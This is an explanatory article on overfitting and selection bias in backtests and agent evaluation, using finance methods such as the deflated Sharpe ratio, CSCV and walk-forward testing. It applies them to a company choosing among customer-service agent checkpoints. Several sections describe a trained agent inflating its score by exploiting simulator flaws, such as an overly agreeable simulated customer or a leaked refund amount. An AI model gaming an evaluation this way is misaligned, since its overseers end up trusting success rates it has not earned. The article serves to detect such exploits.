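Now suppose a researcher tries N independent strategies that are all worthless, and their measured Sharpe ratios vary around zero with standard deviation σ. The best one will have an expected Sharpe ratio of about

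SR₀ = σ[(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. For 100 trials, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracketed expression equals 2.53. If σ is 1, the best of 100 worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, which most investors would consider excellent.

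The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, uses SR₀ as the mark to beat:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + ¼(g₄ − 1)SR²) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, if the returns are daily), and T is the number of periods. Longer backtests are stronger evidence because their Sharpe ratios are less noisy. The skew, g₃, is negative for a strategy that makes small steady profits and occasionally loses a lot. The kurtosis, g₄, measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skew and high kurtosis both make a good Sharpe ratio less reliable, since a backtest may not contain enough of the bad days.

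The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* works through a strategy chosen from 100 trials whose annual Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5. The strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, and its returns had a skew of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. Its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90. The other rows below use the same formula with one input changed at a time.

| Case | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
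|---|---|
| As described | 0.90 |
| One trial, so SR₀ is zero | above 0.999 |
| 1,000 trials | 0.64 |
| 625 days | 0.82 |
| Normally distributed returns | 0.94 |

The 0.90 is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of only SR₀ would have shown a ratio below 2.5. The post describes it as a 90% chance that the strategy makes money, which isn't quite right, because that chance also depends on how many good strategies there were to find.

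Harvey and Liu adjust a backtested Sharpe ratio for the number of strategies tried. They calculate the chance that the best of N worthless strategies would look at least as good as the one observed, then find the Sharpe ratio that a single worthless strategy would have the same chance of reaching. Many investors instead halve any Sharpe ratio from a backtest. Harvey and Liu argue against this because luck can account for much of a mediocre result but little of an outstanding one.

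| Strategy | Reported Sharpe ratio | After 10 trials | After 50 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Betting against volatile shares | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

### The same correction for success rates

A success rate is easier to correct than a Sharpe ratio because each task either succeeds or fails, so the standard error can be calculated from the true rate and the number of tasks. If a checkpoint's true rate is 84%, the standard error of its score on 400 tasks is √(0.84 × 0.16/400), or 1.83 points. If all 100 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best should score about 84 + 2.53 × 1.83 = 88.6%. The company's winner scored 88.5%. At least one of the 100 checkpoints would score that high about half the time, so the winner's fall to 84% on fresh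 tasks is unsurprising. A winning score above about 90% would have been hard to explain by luck alone.

Adding tasks helps more than testing fewer checkpoints. Increasing the tasks from 400 to 1,600 lowers the winner's expected score to 86.3%, while cutting the checkpoints from 100 to 10 instead lowers it only to 86.9%.

The winner's lead over the average is all luck if the checkpoints are equally good, but partly real if some are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula that splits the lead in proportion to the variance from sampling error and the variance from real differences between checkpoints. Suppose the standard deviation of the 100 scores is 3 points. Sampling error, with a standard deviation of 1.83 points, accounts for 1.83²/3², or 37%, of the variance. The best checkpoint should be about 7.6 points above the average,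 of which 37%, or 2.8 points, is luck. An auditor who put the full 3 points into the formula for SR₀ would attribute the entire 7.6 points to luck.

### Counting the trials

There are usually fewer independent trials than checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so if the 400 tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking hardly changes. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2019) explains this with Slepian's lemma. When normally distributed scores have fixed means and variances, their maximum tends to get smaller as their correlations rise. If every pair of checkpoints has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess of the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

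| Correlation between checkpoints | Expected best of 100 | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 87.3% | about 16 |
| 0.9 | 85.5% | about 3 |

The company can estimate ρ from its records by checking how often pairs of checkpoints succeed on the same tasks. Alternatively, it can group similar checkpoints and count each group as one trial, as some traders do with strategies. It should make only one of these adjustments, since both correct for the same overlap. Ignoring the overlap can considerably overstate the effect of luck. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which studies automated model selection, choosing models on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, while a bound that assumes independent errors was 1.30 points. That gap is partly because the two figures measure slightly different things.

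The auditor can avoid estimating ρ by resampling the tasks, as *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does for public leaderboards. Under the paper's rule, the auditor would draw 219 tasks at random from the company's 400, with repeats, and rank all 100 checkpoints on them. The auditor would then subtract the top checkpoint's score on the full 400 from its score on the draw, average this difference over thousands of draws, and multiply by √(219/400) to adjust for the smaller sample. Each drawn task includes the results of all 100 checkpoints, so resampling preserves the correlations between them.

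On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The correction is larger on smaller test sets. It lowers the leader's score on τ²-bench's 114 retail tasks from 84.2% to 82.0%, and the leader's score on its 50 airline tasks from 69.0% to 65.9%, even though only seven models competed. When Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. They warn that it can leave some bias, or correct too much, when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

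#### Runs that nobody recorded

The count should include every scored candidate that the company could have chosen, including abandoned settings, earlier seeds, and a colleague's runs from last month if they used the same tasks. A checkpoint that nobody scored doesn't count. Harvey and Liu note that finance researchers had published at least 316 factors for explaining share returns, and may have tried thousands more that they didn't publish.

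A rough guess at the number of attempts is often good enough because the expected maximum score grows slowly as attempts increase. For equally good, independent checkpoints with a true success rate of 84%, the best of 1,000 should score 90.0% on 400 tasks, only 1.3 points more than the best of 100. When the records are gone, the auditor can instead estimate how many attempts it would take to reach the winning score by luck. Reaching 92% would take roughly 90,000 such checkpoints, more than the company could have trained.

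Counting attempts is harder when each one builds on the last. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on the same small set of questions. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Their formula for a single round doesn't describe later rounds, because part of the current instructions' score is already due to luck. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average without counting attempts, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

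### Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu estimate how often the selection procedure picks something worse than average, rather than how much luck inflated the winner's score. They call their method combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV).

The method starts with a table that has one column for each trial and one row for each period, which here is a task. The auditor divides the rows into an even number of equal blocks. Suppose the company tests four of its checkpoints and divides its 400 tasks into four blocks of 100. Each entry in the resulting table is the number of tasks a checkpoint completed in a block.

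| Block | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 83 | 87 | 80 |
| B | 84 | 86 | 81 | 87 |
| C | 79 | 87 | 84 | 82 |
| D | 84 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

Next, the auditor lists all six ways to choose half of the four blocks. For each one, the auditor finds the checkpoint that did best on the two chosen blocks and checks where it ranks on the other two.

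| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Its score there | Its score on the other blocks | Its place there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 87.0% | 81.5% | 3rd of 4 |
| A, C | 3 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 1st |
| A, D | 3 | 88.5% | 82.5% | 3rd |
| B, C | 2 | 86.5% | 81.5% | 3rd |
| B, D | 3 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 1st |
| C, D | 3 | 87.0% | 84.0% | 3rd |

The method converts each place into a relative rank by counting up from the worst and dividing by the number of trials plus one. Third place out of four becomes 2/5, or 0.4, and first place becomes 4/5, or 0.8. It then takes the logit of that rank, which is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for third place and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for first. The logit is negative whenever the winner ranks below the median. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the chance that the trial with the best score on the selection data ranks below the median on the remaining data. CSCV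 estimates PBO as the share of splits with a negative logit, here four out of six, or 67%. The winners averaged 86.7% on the blocks used to select them and 83.4% on the others.

A real audit needs many more checkpoints and splits. Bailey and colleagues suggest using 16 blocks, which give 12,870 splits, and rejecting anything with a PBO above the customary cut-off of 5%. The splits all reuse the same 400 tasks, so adding more splits makes the calculation finer but adds no evidence.

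When the winner is chosen by luck alone, its rank on the other half is random, so PBO should average about 50%. Bailey and colleagues got values near 100% in one such test, but only because they had adjusted every strategy to a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full period, so any strategy that did well in one half had to do badly in the other. When they gave one of 100 strategies a Sharpe ratio of 1 over 1,000 days, PBO was 70–80%. With a Sharpe ratio of 2 it was 10–20%, and doubling the number of days lowered it to 0–4%.

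#### Why not a single hold-out?

The common alternative is to set aside part of the data and test the winning strategy on it. Bailey and colleagues object that researchers have often already used the hold-out data, or at least know how the market moved in that period. A short hold-out gives noisy results, so choosing a different period may reverse the conclusion. A long one takes away data that the researcher needs to design the strategy, often including the most recent and relevant years. A hold-out test also does not account for how many strategies the researcher tried.

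These objections apply less to a company that can generate new tasks, because it can make the hold-out large and knows that nobody has seen it. The last objection also depends on how people use the hold-out. If the company picks one checkpoint first and scores only that one on fresh tasks, the score is unbiased however many checkpoints it trained. If it then picks another because the result was disappointing, the number of attempts matters again.

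Bailey and colleagues state several limits to their own method:

- The table must contain every trial. Leaving out failures makes PBO too low, and so can adding hopeless trials to make one candidate look good.
- A guided search, in which each attempt builds on the last, contributes only its final result. For an agent this leaves a gap, because if the search used all 400 tasks, both halves of every split contain tasks that it has already fitted.
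- PBO can be high when all the trials are good and nearly equal, since the choice among them is then mostly luck.
- The data may all come from one kind of market, and the method can't detect a change that lies outside them.
- Nobody should choose a strategy by its PBO, because that would overfit the PBO.

The method's most important limit for simulators is that it "does nothing to evaluate the correctness of a backtest". If the backtest uses the wrong trading costs, every figure that CSCV uses reflects those errors.

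### A test on reinforcement-learning traders

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to trained agents that traded ten cryptocurrencies in a replay of five-minute market data. The agents trained on data from February to April 2022 and were tested on data from May to late June, when the market crashed twice. All agents sold all their holdings when a volatility index passed a threshold.

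For each kind of agent, Gort and colleagues tried 50 of the 2,700 possible combinations of settings such as the learning rate. If 5% of the combinations are good, 50 random tries have a 92% chance of including at least one. They compared three learning algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC), validating each combination on ten splits of the training period. They also ran PPO with two conventional validation methods: walk-forward, which uses a single later period, and five-fold cross-validation, which uses each fifth of the data in turn. They then divided the validation returns into 14 blocks and rejected any agent with a PBO of 10% or more.

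| Agent or benchmark | PBO | Return in the test period |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, five-fold | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| PPO, ten splits | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| TD3, ten splits | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | −49.4% |
| SAC, ten splits | 21.3% | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten currencies | – | −47.8% |
| Market index | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues' results give only limited support to their conclusion that the less overfitted agents earned higher returns. PPO with ten splits lost much less than the other agents, but the agent with the lowest PBO lost more than either benchmark, and so did TD3, which also passed. The rejected walk-forward agent lost less than those two agents. The rank correlation between low PBO and high return is 0.5, which is weak evidence from five agents and one two-month test. All five agents would have failed at the customary 5% cut-off.

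The final test was also a backtest. The simulator charged a 0.3% fee but filled every order at the market price with no slippage, on the grounds that these currencies trade in high volumes. If an agent had learned to profit from fills that a real exchange would not give, it would have profited from them in training, in all ten validation splits and in the final test.

### Why a simulator flaw passes

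An agent's score in the simulator is the sum of its real ability, what it earns from the simulator's flaws, and luck. Luck varies between sets of tasks, so it averages out over many tasks, and an agent that ranked first by luck loses its lead when the tasks change. A flaw such as an agreeable simulated customer raises the score in every episode where the agent exploits it, so the gain appears on the tasks used to choose the agent, on fresh tasks, and in every block of a cross-validation. All of these statistics detect only results that fail to repeat, so they can't distinguish an exploit from a real skill.

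Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and a PBO of 55%, so the method correctly classified its performance as luck. They then generated new prices and raised the returns in the first five days of each month. The best version now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54 and a PBO of only 13%. This result was also correct, since the pattern really was in the data. But if someone had built the same pattern into a market simulator by mistake, PBO would have been just as low, and the rule would have earned nothing in a real market that lacked the pattern.

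The same thing can happen with checkpoints. Suppose 99 of the company's 100 checkpoints have a true simulated success rate of 84%, and one has learned to exploit the agreeable customer and reaches 92%. With independent errors, PBO would be roughly 10% on 400 tasks and practically zero on 1,600. PBO would be the same if the extra 8 points came from looking up orders properly. If all 100 had learned the exploit equally well, it wouldn't affect their ranking, and PBO would be about 50%. That would correctly show that the choice among them was luck, but not that all their scores were inflated.

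More data makes the problem worse. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that selection bias is mostly a small-sample effect, which becomes negligible once one candidate has a clear lead. The flaw stays the same size while the uncertainty around it shrinks. In the earlier removal test, 8 of the trained agent's 24 points of gain depended on the agreeable customer, which left 16. If the company keeps adding tasks from the original simulator and the success rates stay at 84% and 60%, the 95% interval for the gain narrows as follows:

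| Simulated tasks | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 to 36.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.2 to 27.8 |
| 10,000 | 22.8 to 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 23.6 to 24.4 |

The interval includes 16 with 100 tasks but not with 1,000. With 100,000 tasks, the company has a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Similarly, Harvey and Liu's three Sharpe ratios don't account for trading costs. Their corrections lower the best strategy's ratio only slightly, to 0.71, but an investor would still have to subtract those costs.

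A flaw that affects only a few tasks can behave like luck. If correct refund amounts leak into only five of the 400 tasks, a checkpoint that benefits from them will do better in some blocks than in others, and its advantage may disappear on fresh tasks. These methods can catch a flaw like that, but not one in the customer or the order system that all tasks share. Trying more checkpoints also gives the company more chances to select one that exploits a flaw. This is the simulation optimisation bias described earlier, and no correction for luck accounts for it.

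### Where the correction still matters

A gain that comes from luck can be mistaken for one that comes from a simulator flaw. If an auditor uses the winner's 88.5% in the formula for D instead of its score on fresh tasks, the simulator-only gain will be 4.5 points too high, and the auditor could spend weeks looking for an exploit to explain the excess. A correction is mainly needed where fresh tasks are scarce, as with a fixed public benchmark, a market with only one history, or trials with real people.

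Suppose the company tests ten versions of its agent with real customers, in 200 conversations each, and every version has a true completion rate of 64%. The standard error of each measured rate is 3.4 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest measured rate should be about 69% by luck. The company would then overestimate the version it chose, even though no simulator was involved.

The audit also consists of many trials. In the removal test, the agreeable customer accounted for 8 points of the gain, with a standard error of 2.8. Suppose the auditor had removed 20 features one at a time. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the largest apparent effect would average about 5 points, and about 4% of such audits would show an effect of 8 points or more by chance. For a single test, that chance is 0.2%. The result would still be fairly good evidence that the agreeable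 customer contributed to the gain, but much weaker than if only one feature had been tested, so the auditor should report the number of features removed along with the largest effect.

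## Testing on held-out tasks, settings and simulators

Adding tasks from the original simulator gave the company a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, because every new task used the same agreeable simulated customer. A held-out test can expose a simulator flaw only if the flaw is absent or different there. The tests below are ordered by how much they change, and each can expose something the one above it misses.

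| Held-out test | What changes | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Random draws within the same tasks, such as the customer's wording | Successes that came from one lucky conversation | Refund amounts the agent memorised from those tasks |
| New tasks | Orders, requests and correct answers | Memorised refund amounts | Reliance on customers who accept 90% of proposals |
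| New settings | Adjustable numbers, such as that 90% | Reliance on that rate of acceptance | An error message that reveals the right amount at any setting |
| A second simulator | The code, the prompts and the model that plays the customer | The revealing error message | Politeness that both models share |
| Later real data | Recorded chats with real customers from after training | Disputes that neither simulated customer would raise | How those customers would have answered the agent |

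The company's 1,000 fresh tasks cover the first two rows, so its 24-point gain has already passed those tests.

### Training and testing on many settings

A simulator's designer has to choose values for things nobody knows exactly, such as the friction in a robot's joints or how often a customer will accept a wrong refund. A policy trained at those values may depend on them. Domain randomisation draws new settings from a chosen range throughout training, so the policy has to do well across that range. The policy can still fit the particular settings drawn in training, and Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) measure how much it does so in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*.

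Write J(θ) for the average reward of a policy θ over the full distribution of settings, and Ĵₙ(θ) for its average over the n settings drawn for training. The simulation optimisation bias is

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

Both maxima are over all policies, and E is the average over possible draws of n settings. The first term is the score measured in training if training finds the best policy for its own settings. The second is the best score any policy could achieve over all settings.

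The bias can't be negative. Muratore and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality, but it also follows from a more direct argument. Let θ* be the best policy over all settings. In any draw, the policy that does best on the drawn settings scores at least as well on those settings as θ* does. Averaged over draws, the winning score is therefore at least the average score of θ*, which is max J(θ).

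Suppose half of all settings have patient customers and half have hurried ones, and the company chooses between two policies.

| Policy | Patient customers | Hurried customers | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions first | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Proposes a solution at once | 60% | 80% | 70% |

If the company draws one setting and keeps the policy that does better there, the winner scores 90% or 80%, which averages 85%, and the bias is 15 points. If it draws two settings, the winner scores 77.5% on average and the bias falls to 7.5 points. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows as the number of settings increases.

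They describe the bias as the result of exploiting a simulator's errors, but the formula covers only errors in the settings that vary. For example, an error message that leaks the refund amount raises both terms equally, so the bias doesn't change.

#### Using the bias to decide when to stop training

Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require knowing the best possible policy. Muratore and colleagues work with the optimality gap, which is how far a candidate policy falls short of the best one over all settings. They estimate it on n fresh settings as

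Ĝₙ(candidate) = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(candidate)

On average, this estimate exceeds the true gap by exactly the simulation optimisation bias, so it is conservative. In the example, no policy beats the question-asking one over all settings, so its true gap is zero. But on one fresh setting, the best policy beats it by 0 or 30 points, which averages 15.

Their training method, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), uses the estimate as follows:

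1. Draw some settings and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets of settings. For each set, train a challenger that starts from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each challenger on the challenger's settings, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the challenger does. If a challenger does worse, try another in its place, and count the difference as zero if none does better.
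4. Resample these differences to get an upper confidence limit for their average.
5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise start again with more settings.

If a challenger gains little from training on the settings it is tested on, the candidate was not closely fitted to its own training settings. The check takes a lot of compute, since each round trains several policies and keeps only one.

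Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compared it with EPOpt, which also randomises settings, and with ordinary training at the manufacturer's values. Each policy had 40 trials on the first machine and 10 on the second. The policies trained on randomised settings worked on the real machines in most cases. Those trained on a single setting had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. All the policies had trained with sensor noise, so noise alone was not enough to make a policy work reliably on the real machines.

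These results support domain randomisation more than they support the stopping rule, because EPOpt has no such rule and also transferred in most cases.

#### When reality lies outside the range

SPOTA's confidence limit assumes that the real setting is drawn from the same distribution as the training settings. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine, and that no existing method could estimate how well a policy would transfer to an unknown distribution. Even if the assumption holds, the limit applies to the average loss over all settings, so the loss in the real setting could be larger.

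Muratore and colleagues found that all the policies did noticeably worse on a real cart than in simulation. They attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Sampling more values of mass and friction would not have reproduced that wear.

Similarly, if the company trains with customers who accept between 60% and 95% of wrong proposals, but real customers accept 30%, testing on new draws from the training range will never reveal the difference, so the held-out settings should extend well beyond it. Muratore and colleagues varied one setting at a time in simulation, with 360 runs at each value, and found that the policy trained on a single setting was more sensitive to the ball's mass, to friction and to delays. The company can plot its trained policy's gain over the reference policy in the same way. If the gain disappears when customers accept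 less than half of wrong proposals, the company can use past chats to help judge whether real customers accept that few.

### Building a second simulator

Suppose another team builds a second simulator for the company, with its own code for the order system and a different language model as the customer. On 1,000 tasks in this simulator, the trained policy completes 75% and the reference policy 61%. The gain is 14 points, down from 24 points in the original simulator.

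The other 10 points have a standard error of about 2.8, for a 95% interval of 4.5 to 15.5 points, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. The second simulator isn't harder either, because the reference policy scores almost the same in both. The trained policy probably relied on something specific to the first simulator. The removal test attributed 8 points to the agreeable customer, so the lack of one in the second simulator may account for most of the loss. The company can check this by making the second simulator's customer equally agreeable. If the gain then rises from 14 points to about 22, the explanation is probably right.

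The surviving 14 points may not be real improvement. They combine the gain in deployment, the reward the trained policy earns from flaws both simulators share, and the effect of the second simulator's own errors, which can raise or lower the score. The policy never trained in the second simulator, so it had no chance to seek out flaws there, but it will still benefit from any flaw it already learned to use in the first.

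Two simulators can easily share flaws, since both teams may have read the same outdated refund rules or used the same scoring rule. Replacing the language model helps, and in the *LOGIGEN* experiment it revealed a sharp drop that did not appear in the training curve. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers across 31 models were more cooperative than people, so a second model may be as cooperative as the first. A simulated customer that follows scripts from real disputes would be cruder but would probably have different flaws.

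Traders can use other countries' stock markets in a similar way. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) took strategies discovered on American shares and tested them in other countries. The average Sharpe ratio fell by about 90%, but much of that drop came from the smaller number of shares in those markets, which limited diversification. In the simplest case, the Sharpe ratio grows with the square root of the number of shares, so it halves in a market with a quarter as many shares, even if the strategy works equally well. After adjusting for this, they found falls of 25% to 50%. The company's reference policy allows a similar correction.

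### Testing forward in time

A new country or simulator may share the flaws of the old one, but future data at least contains events that nobody could have fitted a model to. Traders use several protocols that treat old data as a stand-in for future data.

In walk-forward testing, a trader with five years of prices might fit a strategy on years one to three and test it unchanged on year four. The trader then refits it on years two to four, tests it on year five, and joins the results of the two test years. Every simulated decision uses only earlier data. The company could similarly build the simulated customer from chats up to March, compare its predictions with April's chats, then move both periods forward a month and repeat. If the predictions get worse every time, customers are changing faster than the simulator can follow.

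Each window length the trader tries counts as another trial. *Week 10*, a set of course slides on backtesting, counts 200 signals combined with five cost assumptions and three trading schedules as 3,000 trials.

Information can also leak between training and test data when their time periods overlap. Suppose a model predicts each share's return over the next 20 trading days, and the test period starts on day 101. A training example from day 90 depends on prices up to day 110, so it includes information from the test period. *Purging* removes such examples, here those from days 81 to 100. An *embargo* removes training examples from just after the test period, which can arise in cross-validation. If the test ends on day 200 and the model uses averages of the last 50 days, an example from day 201 mostly describes the test period, so the embargo should last about 50 days.

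The company's chats overlap in the same way. If customers have 30 days to dispute a refund, the company may not know the outcome of a chat on 20 March until 19 April. When it tests on April's data, it should leave such chats out of training. It should also keep all of a customer's chats in either the training set or the test set, because a person who wrote about a broken kettle in March may write about it again in April.

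Purging and embargoes prevent leaks in the data, but they don't stop researchers from using what they already know about the held-out period, a problem Bailey and colleagues raised with hold-outs. The Economist's *False Hope* (2015) gives the example of someone who avoids bank shares when "testing" a strategy on 2007 and 2008, and reports Campbell Harvey's view that the only true test is to wait and see whether a strategy works.

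Paper trading tests a strategy on live prices as they arrive, without risking money, because nobody sends its orders to the market. The strategy can't use future information, and its owner may discover bugs that the backtest didn't reveal. But the fills and costs are still guesses. The company could similarly have its agent draft replies to live customers while staff send their own. This would show whether the agent depends on data that the live system doesn't provide, but not how customers would respond to its drafts.

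Waiting for new data also takes a long time, because after six months an annual Sharpe ratio still has a standard error of about 1.4, which is larger than most good strategies' ratios. The winner of Quantopian's first trading contest later said on its forum that he had chosen shares by searching online for lists of the best performers during the backtest period. His strategy did very well in the contest's one-month test on new data, then failed when the market declined. Even a long wait can't rule out luck, since the ticker-letter strategy passed a 27-year hold-out.

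### What happened to strategies after their backtests

Quantopian was a website where people wrote and backtested trading strategies. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these strategies with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio and similar backtest measures explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance.

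Part of this poor result comes from noise in the later data. Suppose the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1, and each strategy had exactly six months of later results. Even the true ratios would then explain only about a third of the variance in the measured ones. But 2.5% is far below that, and more direct evidence of overfitting is that the more backtests an author had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short. Machine-learning models that used many features of the backtests, including volatility and hedging, explained 17% of the variance on held-out data, so the backtests contained useful information beyond the Sharpe ratio. If the later results came from the same backtesting program, missing trading costs can't explain the shortfall, because both the backtests and the later results would have left them out. Wiecki advised users to keep the latest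 six months aside, run a finished strategy on them once, and discard it if it failed.

Professional investment strategies have also performed worse live than in backtests. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) summarises a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks sold to clients. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live periods 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtest and 0.31 live, and the median decline was 73%. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did as well live as in the backtest, according to Alpha Architect (2018). The banks generally could not change the rules after launch, so later changes are unlikely to explain the decline.

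Overfitting is probably one cause, because the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratios than the simplest did, and a complex strategy has more parts that its designer can adjust to fit the past. But the 215 results are not independent tests. Many of the live periods overlapped, so one bad stretch for a popular type of strategy would have lowered many results together.

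*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) separates these causes better. It examined 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025. With every strategy scaled to the same volatility, the average annual return was 4.1% in the year before launch and 1.0% in the year after. The returns exclude transaction costs, so costs can't explain the fall.

Liu then compared each strategy with the average of all others of its type over the same months. This average serves much the same purpose as the company's reference policy, because it shows what anyone following that kind of strategy would have earned in the period. Relative to this average, a strategy's backtest had almost no value for predicting its live return. The strategies had done well mostly because their whole type had done well. Strategies launched after the most favourable conditions had declines more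 than four percentage points worse than those launched after the least favourable.

This looks like a changed market rather than overfitting, but the two are hard to separate. If institutions tend to launch whichever type of strategy has recently done best, they are also selecting on luck, but among types of strategy rather than individual rules. Institutions also don't publish the strategies they decided not to launch, so Liu's sample had already passed one round of selection.

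#### Decay after publication

Academic strategies allow a cleaner comparison because we know both when the discoverers' data ended and when their paper was published. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used both dates for 97 characteristics that had predicted share returns. The two dates were 56 months apart on average. Between them, the data were new but few traders knew about the discovery.

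Compared with the original data, returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting and similar statistical biases, because traders who read early drafts may have caused part of that drop. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the strategy and reduced its profit by using it. Consistent with this, returns after publication were lower for strategies that use easily traded shares.

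Falck and colleagues found a similar fall of 43% in the Sharpe ratio after publication, but their evidence points more towards overfitting. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in how much strategies declined. That fits either overfitting or competition from traders, since recent researchers may search harder and recent traders may react faster. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%, while measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy added almost nothing. These findings don't directly contradict McLean and Pontiff's, because competition could reduce every strategy's performance by a similar amount, which would lower the average without explaining why some fell further than others.

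An auditor can easily copy one test for signs of overfitting. Falck and colleagues removed a random tenth of the shares, recalculated a trading strategy's Sharpe ratio, and repeated this 100 times. Strategies whose ratios varied widely tended to decline more later, while the statistical significance of the original result only weakly predicted the decline. The company could similarly remove random groups of similar tasks to see whether a few groups produce most of its gain.

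Both studies measure the returns of paper portfolios before and after publication, so missing trading costs explain little of the decay. Costs do reduce the returns that remain after publication, and once they were subtracted, the average strategy in *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* earned roughly nothing.

A test before deployment does not reproduce the decline due to competition or the rise in refund requests that would follow if word spread that the company's agent approves them easily.

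### Models that already know the test period

A language model complicates any test on past data, because its training data may include what happened next. The model can then pick winning shares in a backtest of 2021 without any skill at forecasting.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared two periods in which the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% in mid-2021 and 13.4% in late 2024. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period. When Li and colleagues altered the inputs for well-known shares, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with random ones, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

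Neither result proves that the agents were using memory. Two periods with the same market return can differ in other ways, and an agent that usually predicts a rise will also ignore changes in its inputs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the first of these two points in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 studies of language-model trading. They also found that 11 of the 16 studies where memory could be a problem disclosed nothing about whether the model had seen the test period. A useful control would be to run a simple trading rule, which has no memory, in both periods and subtract its decline from the agents'.

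*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested memory directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

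But this knowledge did not produce measurable trading skill. In 91 runs with six models, Wang found no significant return beyond what market and style exposure would explain, even in 2020 and 2022, which every model's training data could have covered. In the crash of 2020, the agents on average held 69% of their money in shares at the peak and 14% at the bottom, whereas a trader who remembered the crash would probably have sold before it and bought at the bottom. Wang hid company names and dates in about half of the setups, which may have kept the models from recognising the period. An auditor therefore has to measure both whether a model remembers the test period and whether that memory raises its score.

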